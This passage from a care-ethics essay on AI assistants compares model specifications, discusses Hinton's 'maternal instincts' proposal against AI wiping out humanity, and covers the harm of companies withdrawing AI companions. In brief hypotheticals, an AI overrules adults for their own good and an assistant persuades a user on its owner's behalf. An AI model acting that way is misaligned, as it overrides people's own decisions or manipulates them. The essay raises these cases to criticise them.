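Mowshowitz regrets that the new version removed references to kindness and to loving humanity, which OpenAI treated as matters of style. He contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach is closer to what Kittay calls the virtue of care. A caring disposition would help when Luis puts his coat on to go to work, a situation no rule is likely to mention. But it is much easier for outsiders to test whether a model makes false promises than whether it has a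 good character, so Luis needs firm rules as well.

OpenAI, explaining its approach to the Model Spec, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to obey only instructions that it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. This is a strong argument against a model that overrules Ana for her own good, but a much weaker one against kindness, because a kind nurse can respect a patient's decisions.

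Some researchers use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the aim of making AI systems good for people over a whole relationship, during which what users want may change. Kirk and colleagues' results show why ratings of single conversations are a poor guide to whether a system achieves this. A related idea is that an assistant should follow the norms of the role it plays, as a nurse or a tutor does. That is difficult when the roles conflict. Ana's tablet is both her adviser and her father's companion. If Luis complained to it about her, a friend in its place might keep the complaint private, while a nurse might have to report it.

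### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants AI systems to have a much stronger form of care. He worries that AI systems more intelligent than people might want to get rid of humanity. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". In remarks published in TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, Hinton argues that a mother controlled by her baby is our only model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thinks most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instincts, because they would not want us to die. He admits that the technical details are unclear.

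A baby's cries influence its mother because she already cares about it. The same kind of attachment weakens Ana's position against Marco, because she cannot walk away from Luis. Hinton in effect wants AI systems to be just as unable to walk away from people.

Even if this kept humanity alive, it would be a poor guide to how AI should treat adults. Held's mothering person tries to make the child able to act without her, but people might never outgrow a superintelligent mother. Such a mother could, with good intentions, stop Luis from tasting wine and Ana from taking a risky job. Mothers also tend to put their own children first. If Ana's assistant put her first, other people would have reason to fear it. If it felt equally maternal towards everyone, it would still need a way to decide between Ana and Marco.

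Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of an approach he had advocated for years. According to The Decoder, LeCun wants designers to hard-wire a system's objectives and add guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. These guardrails can conflict. If Marco owned the assistant and told it to persuade Ana that she had no reason to complain, a subservient assistant would obey, but an empathetic one would hesitate.

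Others doubt that machines can care at all. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. It adds that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how a system will behave when incentives change, and that the maternal instinct is partly a myth. Care ethicists have reason to welcome the last point, because treating care as an instinct makes it easier to overlook the skill and work involved, and to assume that daughters will do it.

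We can judge a machine that acts as if it has a caring attitude without settling whether it could have one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with the warm versions made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A warm manner can therefore change what users believe about a system whether or not the system feels anything. If it feels nothing, a chatbot that professes love resembles Joan pretending to be fond of Luis so that Ana will keep employing her. A chatbot can still do some of the work of care without professing love, but it should not be Luis's only company, because he has reason to want some of those who are kind to him to mean it.

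### The commercial interest in attachment

A company that writes care into its rules still has to make money. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures, then into a count of daily users and finally into quarterly revenue. These figures look the same for a lonely man who talks to an AI companion all evening because it helps him and for one who can't stop. If either man feels better and goes out to see a friend, that may show up as a loss.

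Companies can reduce cultivated dependence when they try. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI said that its work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. This is encouraging, but the figure measures ChatGPT's responses against the company's own standard, not whether users end up with more people in their lives. Companies could test that with trials like Zhao and colleagues' before giving a chatbot a warmer personality.

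### When a company withdraws a companion

Suddenly ending people's dependence on AI can hurt the people who need protection. On 15 July 2026, China introduced rules that prohibit human-like AI services from inducing emotional dependence, damaging users' real relationships, or providing children with virtual partners or relatives. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; Jiang, 2026) reports that at least two major platforms removed the companions users had created that same day.

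Jiang describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and used to message her companion, Ai Rui, after finishing work at about one in the morning. In their last conversation they planned dinner. She told him to wait for her to come home, and in reply she got a message that the companion no longer existed. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and did not notice.

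A graduate student whom Jiang interviewed saw the notice of the shutdown on 3 July, twelve days before it happened. Users could take screenshots or move selected conversations to a separate app, but this did not help the student, because somebody else had created the character she talked to. Cheng did not try to move Ai Rui, and Jiang places her among the users who thought a companion would not be the same after a move.

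OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that users were still campaigning to get it back eight months later. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for others to run, without the data or methods behind it. Even a change of personality can be painful. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users responded with grief when a company updated their AI companion.

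The model cannot meaningfully owe these users continuity, because it does not decide whether it stays available. The company decides that, and it has often encouraged people to rely on the model and made money when they did. Goodin's principle that we have special responsibilities to people who are specially vulnerable to our choices therefore applies to the company. Users could also reasonably reject a principle that let companies encourage attachment to a model and then withdraw it without warning, since people need to be able to count on what they value.

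Companies can reasonably object to running every old model for ever, particularly if a model harms some of its users. A more defensible principle would require them to give several months' notice before retiring a model, let people keep their conversations and direct those in distress to human help. Releasing the model publicly would let some users keep their companion, but it could leave a person in crisis alone with a copy that nobody monitors.

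Care requires attention to the people who will find the change hardest. Cheng had told nobody about Ai Rui, so no friend knew that she might need company that week. Luis could not understand even an early notice. He would only know that the voice beside his chair had gone, and Ana would have to comfort him. A company that sells assistants for people like Luis also owes a warning to those who look after them, early enough for someone familiar to start sitting with them in the evenings before the voice stops.
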